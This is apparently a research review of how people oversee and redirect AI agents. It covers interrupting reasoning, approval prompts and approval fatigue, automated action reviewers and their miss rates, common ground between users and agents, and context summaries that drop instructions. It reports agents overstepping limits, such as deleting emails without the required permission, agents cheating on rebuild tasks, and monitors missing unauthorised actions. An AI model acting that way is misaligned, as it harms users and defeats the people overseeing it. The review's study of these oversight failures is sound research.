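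- An update corrected the problem itself. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. When it came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the resulting errors involved self-doubt, in which the model questioned whether the correction was genuine and carried on with the original problem. This happened even though its instructions had told it to expect updates.

A larger model did not solve the problem. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 53% of cases, compared with 31% for the 20B version.

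Wu and colleagues partly remedied self-doubt by following the update with a few sentences in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss of accuracy on the easier mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder ones. With these sentences, continuing from the interrupted reasoning usually took less text than starting again. However, the remedy suppresses a doubt that is sometimes justified, since text that reaches an agent may come from a web page or a file instead of its user.

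These results provide little evidence about today's coding agents, whose harnesses deliver a message between steps or cancel the model's output before delivering it. They are more relevant to developers who want to shorten the wait by inserting messages into the model's reasoning. The main tests used open-weight models because the providers of closed models do not let outsiders edit reasoning in progress. Wu and colleagues could only approximate the test on GPT-5.4-Mini, by turning off its built-in reasoning and having it write its reasoning as part of the answer. All three failures also appeared in that version.

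### Unannounced changes and work that the user takes over

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder form of redirection, in which simulated customers change their minds partway through a task without fully announcing it. On shop tasks, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that never asked questions succeeded in 33% of cases after such a change. A version that asked questions, kept track of the customer's requirements and checked them succeeded in 62%. On airline tasks, no version exceeded 41%. An agent cannot follow a direction that its user hasn't given, so part of its job here is to find out that something has changed.

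*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when users take over part of the work, which is common in programming. It found that users had changed the code themselves in 59% of a collection of real sessions with coding agents.

In the experiment, nine models attempted 200 repair tasks. Up to three times per task, when an agent reached the relevant code, the test system made a small, plausible but wrong edit there and sent a message presenting it as the user's work. The average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. The success rates of the two strongest models fell only slightly, from 85.2% to 83.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 80.5% to 79.2% for GPT-5.5, while Qwen3-Coder-480B's fell by 16.5 points. On a set of 25 longer tasks, however, Opus 4.8 lost ten points and GPT-5.5 lost eight, so their resilience may not extend to the work that people now give to agents.

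Edits that were compatible with the task made almost no difference, which suggests that agents failed because the other edits conflicted with the task, not because the code changed while they were working. In 63% of the failures that Tan and colleagues examined, the agent had left the user's faulty code in place. When Opus 4.8 failed, it had usually replaced the faulty code, but often with another mistake. Telling the agent about the edit in a message did not reliably help.

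Because the edits are wrong by design, the benchmark rewards agents for overruling the user. An agent that reverted every edit it had not made itself could score well. That agent would be a poor partner for the billing manager, because if she restored the closed accounts by hand and handed the copy back, it would remove them again.

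## Approval requests and human attention

After the trouble with the closed accounts, the billing manager could set the harness to require her approval before every action. Each request would show her what the agent was about to do, and she could refuse. Many people believe this is enough to make an agent observable and directable. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call such requests the most common safeguard for agents that act on a user's behalf.

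The belief depends on the assumption that the person reads the request, understands what will happen if they allow it, has time to work this out, and can refuse without losing much.

### Reading the requests

People who have to answer many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which are requests to allow a single action. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%.

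Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which never gets tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received in the company's own use. To find out whether people read the requests, researchers have to plant one that any attentive reader would refuse.

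Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in approval prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

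Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people and do not show how any one person's responses changed as they tired.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6%.

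Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the article that announced the product as the default. The testers were also working outside their own projects and had nothing at stake. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, suggests that this matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the experiments showing this bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. A developer guarding her own company's database would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but nobody knows how many more.

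People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

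Participants approved two in five of the unrequested actions, even though the conditions were much easier than in Anthropic's study. There were only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third called for a refusal. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, since 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how software practitioners say they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered questions on the topic, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This closer look helps only if they read enough of a request to notice that it is one of these.

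People may read approval requests less carefully as an agent becomes more reliable. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises research on older automation that treats complacency as a matter of attention, with people looking less at whatever the automation is handling. The more often an agent is right, the less a person gains by reading its next request.

### Understanding the consequences

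The manager's agent would ask for permission to run a conversion script. The request would look the same whether or not the script left out closed accounts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports about agents and files, found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Even a careful reader may be unable to infer the effect from the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files and rebuilding a program. Each project's settings determine what the command deletes, so it can remove only files that the computer can regenerate in one project but the source code and its history in another.

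Sometimes the danger lies in a step before the one the user is asked to approve. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions using one of four displays. Half the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set.

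| What the display showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

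Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Stating the combined effect did not help when a request's violation depended on a chain of steps, and participants using either display approved 7 of 30 such requests.

People may not realise that they have misunderstood. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent ones and remained highly confident, in some cases after running generic checks that could not have revealed the problem.

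Better displays also take longer to read. If the manager's agent made 300 requests, she would need about 80 minutes to review them with the shortest display and two and three-quarter hours with the best one, whereas she could read the entire trace in two hours. A practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

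### The cost of refusing

Approving an action usually takes one key press. Refusing it stops the work until the person decides what the agent should do instead. Even a small extra effort can discourage people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort.

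Refusals can also be too imprecise. If the manager refuses to let the agent run a script, the agent may reasonably write another that does the same thing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

Many users avoid the choice by configuring the harness not to request approval. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some users allowed every command, and far more allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules for Python among users inside OpenAI.

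Yan tested whether people would do better if they set rules before the work began. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the work. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, fewer than people who were asked about every action, but reported feeling just as much in control.

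### Automated review

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, handles most approvals. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation lists it as the default mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code.

The harness first applies the user's own rules, blocking what the user has forbidden and still asking about anything the user wants to review. It ignores rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with a few exceptions. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

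The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. In the original design, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. It then reasons at greater length about the actions it flagged and allows those it finds acceptable.

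When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the person. Auto mode resumes once the person approves the action. If nobody is there to ask, the action does not run and the agent carries on with other work.

The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation. If the manager writes "don't switch the live database until I've checked the bills", the classifier should block the switch until she lifts the limit, even if the agent judges that she has checked them. But the classifier rereads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit is lost if the harness drops her message while summarising a long context. Anthropic recommends a permanent rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

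In Anthropic's tests, the complete system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

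Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August study.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

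OpenAI's Auto-review uses an automated reviewer, instead of a person, to approve or refuse actions that would take an agent outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can act freely. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask its user in three. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. OpenAI's documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits do not change.

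Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar feature. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. The reviewer can open the files that a command would run, so it could find out what "clean" means in a given project.

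The three companies measured different things on different work, so their figures do not show which reviewer is best. All three reviewers look mainly for actions that are dangerous or that the user did not authorise, so even a reviewer that caught every such action would probably let the agent merge the tax-exempt accounts.

### Plans and single actions

Anthropic's users behaved very differently when Claude presented a plan. They rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions.

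Part of the explanation may be that people read plans more carefully. The user sees a plan once, before the work starts, and it describes the work in terms the user can judge. Rejecting a plan also takes little effort. In Claude Code, the user can choose to keep planning and say what to change, or open the plan in an editor and rewrite it. But plans may also contain more that needs changing. Anthropic has not reported a test with planted errors in plans, so the 39% does not show how many bad plans people catch.

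Refusing a command usually blocks it, whereas rejecting a plan often continues a negotiation about what to do. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this co-planning and class it as oversight that prevents trouble instead of reacting to it. Co-planning is closer to the joint activity that Klein and colleagues described than a series of yes-or-no questions is.

A plan shows only what the agent intends to do, and a vague plan may not show even that. The manager would object to a plan to merge all rows with the same name and address, but she would probably accept one worded only as "remove duplicates".

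When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the first option is to continue in auto mode. With that option, the user judges the approach and the classifier screens the actions.

### Saved attention and lost knowledge

A person can give careful attention to only so many approval requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a person for approval five times with one that asks three hundred times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is ready to approve anything, so the system that asks more often can be less safe. Automated review would save the person's attention for the few decisions that need it.

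The August study supports the first half of this argument, because the classifier caught far more than the testers did. There is less evidence that people use the saved attention well. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked those seven 53.9% of the time, no more often than people who reviewed all 18 actions themselves. With only 18 actions there was little fatigue to relieve, so a longer session might give a different result.

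The opposing view is that the prompts taught people something. The programmer kjetiljd writes that they were annoying but "forced you to see what the agent was about to do", and that without them users easily become passive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's point about fading skills to agents, arguing that people who hand over more work have fewer occasions to look for evidence and question what they find.

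Auto mode returns to manual approval when the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent, which may be hours into a task. The person must then judge an unusual action after seeing few or none of the steps that led to it, much like a pilot who has to take over when something goes wrong and the autopilot disconnects.

Keeping every prompt would not solve this, because people learn little from requests they approve without reading. Mitchell and colleagues count repeated approvals as part of the problem. They recommend pausing at carefully chosen points, rotating supervisors, and having them practice to preserve their skills. People can also learn about an agent by reviewing its finished work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.9% of practitioners said they manually reviewed their agents' changes. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether those who use automated review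 come to understand their agents less well.

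## Common ground in conversation with an agent

A person can read every approval request carefully and still not know whether the agent means the same thing by a word as they do. Suppose the billing manager takes over the school accounts, because many schools have a second account for exempt purchases. She marks the accounts that must stay separate and types "School accounts done". The agent takes this to mean that she has converted them too, so it runs its script on all the other accounts and reports "Conversion done". She assumes that this includes the schools. Nobody has converted them, so they will be missing from the new database when the business switches to it.

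### How words become common ground

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that all collective action depends on common ground. They define grounding as the process by which people try to make what has been said part of their common ground.

Saying something isn't enough to add it to common ground. In an example from *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may hear "She's sleeping", think that Ann means Diane, or conclude that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann then believes that Bob knows about Connie's job, but he has understood something else, and their next remarks may add to the misunderstanding.

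Clark and Schaefer divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one party says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. If the evidence points to a problem, either party can start a repair by asking, correcting or rephrasing. The contribution is complete when both believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. This standard, called the grounding criterion, varies with what is at stake. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, whereas someone listening to gossip may only need to nod.

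Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. The table's last column adds what an agent might offer after the manager explains her tax rule.

| Evidence | Between people | From an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | The listener keeps looking at the speaker. | The harness shows that the agent is still working. |
| Relevant next contribution | The listener answers the question. | The agent starts the next step. |
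| Acknowledgement | The listener says "uh huh". | The agent writes "Got it". |
| Demonstration | The listener paraphrases the message. | The agent shows what it would do with one school's two accounts. |
| Display | The listener repeats the exact words. | The agent quotes the rule. |

The ranking suits speech, where a listener may mishear. A harness delivers the manager's text exactly, so an agent that quotes her rule shows only that it received the rule. A demonstration is better evidence of understanding, because she can see whether the agent would merge the two accounts.

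Even good evidence of understanding can later prove wrong. In one conversation that Clark and Schaefer analyse, a speaker asks who "evaluates" a property, meaning who decides the asking price, and hears that the building society's surveyor does. Only this answer reveals the misunderstanding. An agent's next action can reveal one in the same way, but only if the user sees the action and knows what it should have been.

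Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed in *Referring as a collaborative process* that people in conversation also try to minimise their combined effort. Speakers would rather offer a short, imperfect phrase and let their partner query it than compose a perfect one. This is sensible with a partner who asks when in doubt, but with an agent that doesn't ask, the short phrase saves effort at first and may require far more later.

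### Context, mental models and agreement

The manager and the agent have common ground only if they understand the two "done" messages in the same way and each knows that the other does. It isn't enough that both messages are in the agent's context window and that the manager can scroll back to them.

Experiments often fail to separate having information from having it as common ground. According to *Unconfounding Common Ground*, to demonstrate an effect of common ground, researchers must keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common. By this standard, an agent that uses a fact from its context has shown only that it has the fact. A better test would give the agent the same note about exempt accounts twice, telling it once that the manager wrote the note and once that she has never seen it. An agent that kept track of common ground would explain the note to her only in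 the second case.

A shared mental model differs from common ground because it is only a similar understanding of the task. Two pilots trained on the same aircraft have one before they meet, but neither knows yet what the other has noticed about today's flight. Klein and colleagues describe common ground as a process of testing and repairing mutual understanding, and suggest that differences in viewpoint can improve the work because the parties have to reconcile them. People can therefore have common ground without thinking alike. The manager doesn't need to know how the conversion script works, but she and the agent need to know which of them is converting the schools, and to know that they both know it.

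Agreement is weaker still, because people can agree to a sentence that they understand differently. Klein and colleagues describe how Gary gave a talk with an exercise in Scotland and arranged for his colleague Dave to repeat it in Vienna. Gary asked his production associate, Veronica, to give Dave the presentation, by which he meant both the slides and the handouts for the exercise. She sent only the slides. Dave confirmed that he had received the material, which strengthened Gary's mistaken belief that Dave had everything, and Dave nearly went to Vienna without the handouts.

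### When each party thinks the other knows

In the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, one party mistakes another's lack of questions for knowledge, and several parties can make this mistake at once. Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami that an airline dispatcher rerouted around thunderstorms, with the agreement of the captain and the first air traffic control centre. The next centre rejected the change and put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controller knew about the storms, but the controller had incomplete weather data and was concentrating on other routes. Each assumed the other was working from the same assessment. The dispatcher could have corrected them but thought the matter was closed. The aircraft circled behind the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through them to land.

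Such errors tend to grow. Once the first party has made the wrong assumption, they use it to interpret everything the other does and explain away whatever doesn't fit. If the billing manager notices that the new database has fewer customers than she expected, she may put this down to the merging.

Klein and colleagues borrow a four-step ladder from Clark to explain how people come to rely on such assumptions. The recipient of a message has to notice it, read it, understand it and act on it. Someone who acts on a message has probably read it, so inferring a lower step from a higher one is usually safe. Inferring a higher step from a lower one is much riskier, as when someone assumes that people have understood a message because they received it. With an agent, even action is weak evidence of understanding, as when the agent misread "School accounts done" and acted on it anyway.

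Klein and colleagues think Gary should have explained his purpose, which was for Dave to run the same session. They doubt that asking Veronica to report back what she understood would have helped, because she would have described what she was sending only if she had already been unsure about it. This doubt applies less to an agent, which can report back every time with little effort, although the manager would have to read all the reports. Telling the agent the purpose would still help. If it knew that every customer, including every school, had to receive a correct bill from the new database, it would have a reason to check whether the schools were in it.

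### How often models ask and check

Research on grounding in language models began by comparing them with people. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used 300 conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own version of the next message. The researchers counted three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain one. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their turns, while GPT-3.5 asked them in 11% and never asked for clarification.

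A model could match people's totals and still ask at the wrong moments, so the researchers also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of turns on which the person and the model agree on whether to use a given act, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-3.5 averaged about 0.11 for follow-up questions and acknowledgements and almost zero for clarifying questions. Two people compared in the same way on the emotional-support conversations reached only about 0.38, so there is often more than one good moment to ask.

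When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, its follow-up questions in these conversations rose to 42% of turns, 1.5 times the human rate. But the timing of its clarifying questions became slightly worse than chance.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat to conversations in which a person played the assistant. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to the chatbots, compared with 3% of their messages to the human assistants. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. The human assistants asked just as rarely, but they seem to have needed to less often. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The comparison is rough because the two groups of users wanted different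 things.

Failures also came in clusters. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of conversations showed signs of a grounding failure at the first turn. After a turn with such signs, the chance of seeing them in the next turn rose to 30%. Early failures may cause later ones, but a difficult request could also cause both.

These figures include only the misunderstandings that users noticed. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) argues that a misunderstanding has the worst consequences when neither party notices it. It cites a 2016 experiment in which people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent.

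Shaikh and colleagues used the ChatGPT logs to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages. The right response to each message is to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or do neither, and a model scores a point for choosing correctly. The models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and about 2% of the time when one was.

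The low score somewhat overstates the problem. RIFTS labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that calls for clarification, but many people would rather have a list of common causes first. A program trained on the logs assigned these labels. When a separately trained version of that program was used to decide when a small Llama model should ask a question, the model's score rose to 54%, but the gain is partly circular because the labels and the decisions came from versions of the same program.

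### A puzzle for a person and a model

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a task that a pair can complete only by reaching an understanding, because counting the questions they ask can't show whether they have reached one. The Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. The Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and has to build the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions. Each pair solved a practice puzzle and then four more that reused the same pieces in new arrangements.

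In February 2026, the researchers reported results from 40 people who each worked with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. For half the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message. The researchers recorded whether the final pattern was exactly right, how many words the pair used and how they referred to the pieces. They also had GPT-5.2 label each message as a presentation, clarification, repair or acceptance.

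Pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 solved significantly more puzzles with a shared view than without one. In earlier experiments, pairs of people without a shared view compensated by talking more, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words either way. When the person was the Helper, both parties clarified and corrected less without the shared view, although they had more need to. When the person was the Worker, they often replied with little more than "ok done", from which GPT-4.1 could not tell whether they had placed the right piece.

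The messages show why people may have given up checking. One person asked "is that right?", and GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another had to tell it to rotate a piece, then repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People soon shortened their descriptions to phrases like "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept repeating the full description. Some people also adopted GPT-4.1's identification numbers for the pieces, so people did most of the adapting. The pairs' success rate did not improve over the four puzzles.

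The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and the human pairs it compared them with came from earlier research. Poelitz and colleagues stress that the results apply to GPT-4.1 and that other models or interfaces may behave differently. The benefit of the shared view depends less on the model, since it lets a partner spot an error that neither has mentioned. A count of converted accounts by type of customer would let the billing manager spot such an error, because it would show no schools.

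### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often work out what they want as they go along. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models cope with this by splitting complete requests into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours. But Jay loses eight snowballs an hour to melting, so he needs five hours.

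Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score fell from 90% when the model received the whole request at once to 65% when it received the request in pieces. Scores fell even with only two turns. Models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier answers when the missing details arrived. Access to the text was evidently not enough for them to answer well, since the context eventually contained everything they needed.

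Laban and colleagues distinguish a model's aptitude, how well it does in its best conversations, from its unreliability, the gap between its best and worst conversations. *SeDT* (2026), which proposes a remedy, gives their figures as a 16% fall in aptitude and a 112% rise in unreliability. The models could still do most of the tasks, but their success depended much more on how a particular conversation went.

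The simulated users eventually supplied every detail and stayed on topic, so Laban and colleagues believe that real conversations go worse. But a real user who saw "three hours" might immediately say that it was wrong.

Newer models still have the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) found that all five models it tested did worse when requests came in pieces. The losses were relatively large on database queries and "Actions" tasks, both of which resemble an agent's work. The models that did best with complete requests did not always lose the least. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. The highest-scoring model, 5.6 Luna, still lost an average of 5.4 points on F1, a measure of accuracy. That is much less than the 25 points lost in the 2025 experiment, but the tasks and scoring differ too much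 to show how far models have improved.

### Does training teach models to presume?

Many developers train models on preferences. A person or another model compares replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind the judge preferred. If the judge sees only the next reply and not the rest of the conversation, it has little reason to prefer a clarifying question, because it can't see the better answer the question might have led to.

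Shaikh and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023 by training a small open model, Mistral 7B, on preference data and saving ten versions of it along the way. The longer the model trained, the less it agreed with people about when to use each of the three grounding acts (correlations between −0.70 and −0.89). An earlier stage of training, on example answers, had no measurable effect. In the preference data, questions were less common in the preferred replies (13.8%) than in the rejected ones (18.4%).

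Preference training had mixed effects on Mistral's grounding acts. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns to 16%, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. The timing of the acknowledgements also became less like people's. A misplaced acknowledgement can do more harm than silence, because the user takes it as evidence of understanding.

This is good evidence that preference training contributes to the problem, but probably not the only cause. The experiment with saved versions used one small model and conversations about emotional support, and that model's timing was already poor before preference training began. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) add that models lean towards following instructions even without special training, probably because the text they learn from contains many instructional articles. Neither study shows how large the effect is in current agents, whose developers may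 also reward them for completing tasks.

Training can also reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught five models to hold back an answer until they had the whole request. The standard was the answer each model gave when it had the complete request from the start. The paper describes this kind of failure as "largely closeable", although the models named in its results are small and the tests had only about 100 requests per task. Learning to wait would not obviously help with "School accounts done", which looks complete to both the manager and the agent.

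## Common ground across long tasks, memory and handovers

On the first day of the migration, the billing manager told the agent not to switch the live database until she had compared the old and new bills, and the agent agreed. Three weeks later, the harness has replaced the early conversation with a summary, the agent has saved notes about her wishes, she has spent most of her time on other work, and a new agent is about to take over the migration. After any of these changes, the manager and the agent may no longer both know about her instruction, and none of the changes produces an error message.

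### What summaries leave out

When the context window fills up, most harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary alone. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, so the summary does not show which one happened.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) checked which task rules stayed in agents' summaries as the agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch. The task had three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness prompted the models to keep constraints. Each summary drew on the one before, so nothing could restore a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules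 per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

This had little effect on task scores, because the agents could reread their own files, which contained their progress but not the rules. Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The manager's limit on the live database is an instruction about what to leave alone.

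In the program-building tests, the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so lost rules cannot explain why they began. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about behaviour. The researchers modelled an experiment on an incident in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to an AI alignment director at Meta who had told it to confirm before acting. Their agent had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for permission. Before the harness summarised the conversation, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

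*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether agents overstep their limits because summarizing shortens the context or because the summary leaves the limits out. It used four kinds of work in which agents often overstepped. Agents given the full context or a summary that kept the limits never overstepped, while those given a summary without the limits did so in 87% of cases.

Harnesses can therefore shorten the context safely if they protect the limits. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy lasting instructions to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. Ordinary summaries, mostly by open-weight models, kept 17% of these instructions on average, while the list kept over 90%. On test questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to at least 93%.

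### Proposals stored as agreements

Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that the harness can load into later ones. A memory can hold many facts about a user without showing what the user has agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the term "grounding awareness" for an agent's ability to distinguish what it knows about a user from what the user has agreed to.

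In one of their scenarios, an assistant offers to accept invitations from now on whenever the user's calendar is free. One user makes this the default. Another ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites each user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept at once for the first user but ask the second.

Chen and colleagues wrote 160 such scenarios in five versions each, which gave 800 tests. The user accepts the proposal, ignores it, accepts it only for certain situations, or accepts it and later changes it. In the fifth version the assistant never makes it. The scenarios are spread over histories of 18 conversations. The main score, sensitivity, compares the first two versions:

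$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x_i^{G})\,s(x_i^{I}).$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $x_i^{G}$ is the test after the user accepted proposal $i$, $x_i^{I}$ is the same test after the user ignored it, and $s$ is 1 if the agent acts correctly and 0 otherwise. An agent that always acts or always asks scores zero.

Four models scored between 0.00 and 0.23 with four memory systems, and no higher than 0.14 with the full history in their context. Two of the memory systems scored 0.75 on existing tests of remembering users' preferences and updated facts, so forgetting is not the main problem. The scoring is strict, and an agent fails if it acts on an ignored proposal, even if it states its assumption. A more lenient rule raised one agent's score from 0.21 to 0.37. All four models were small and fast, so larger models may do better.

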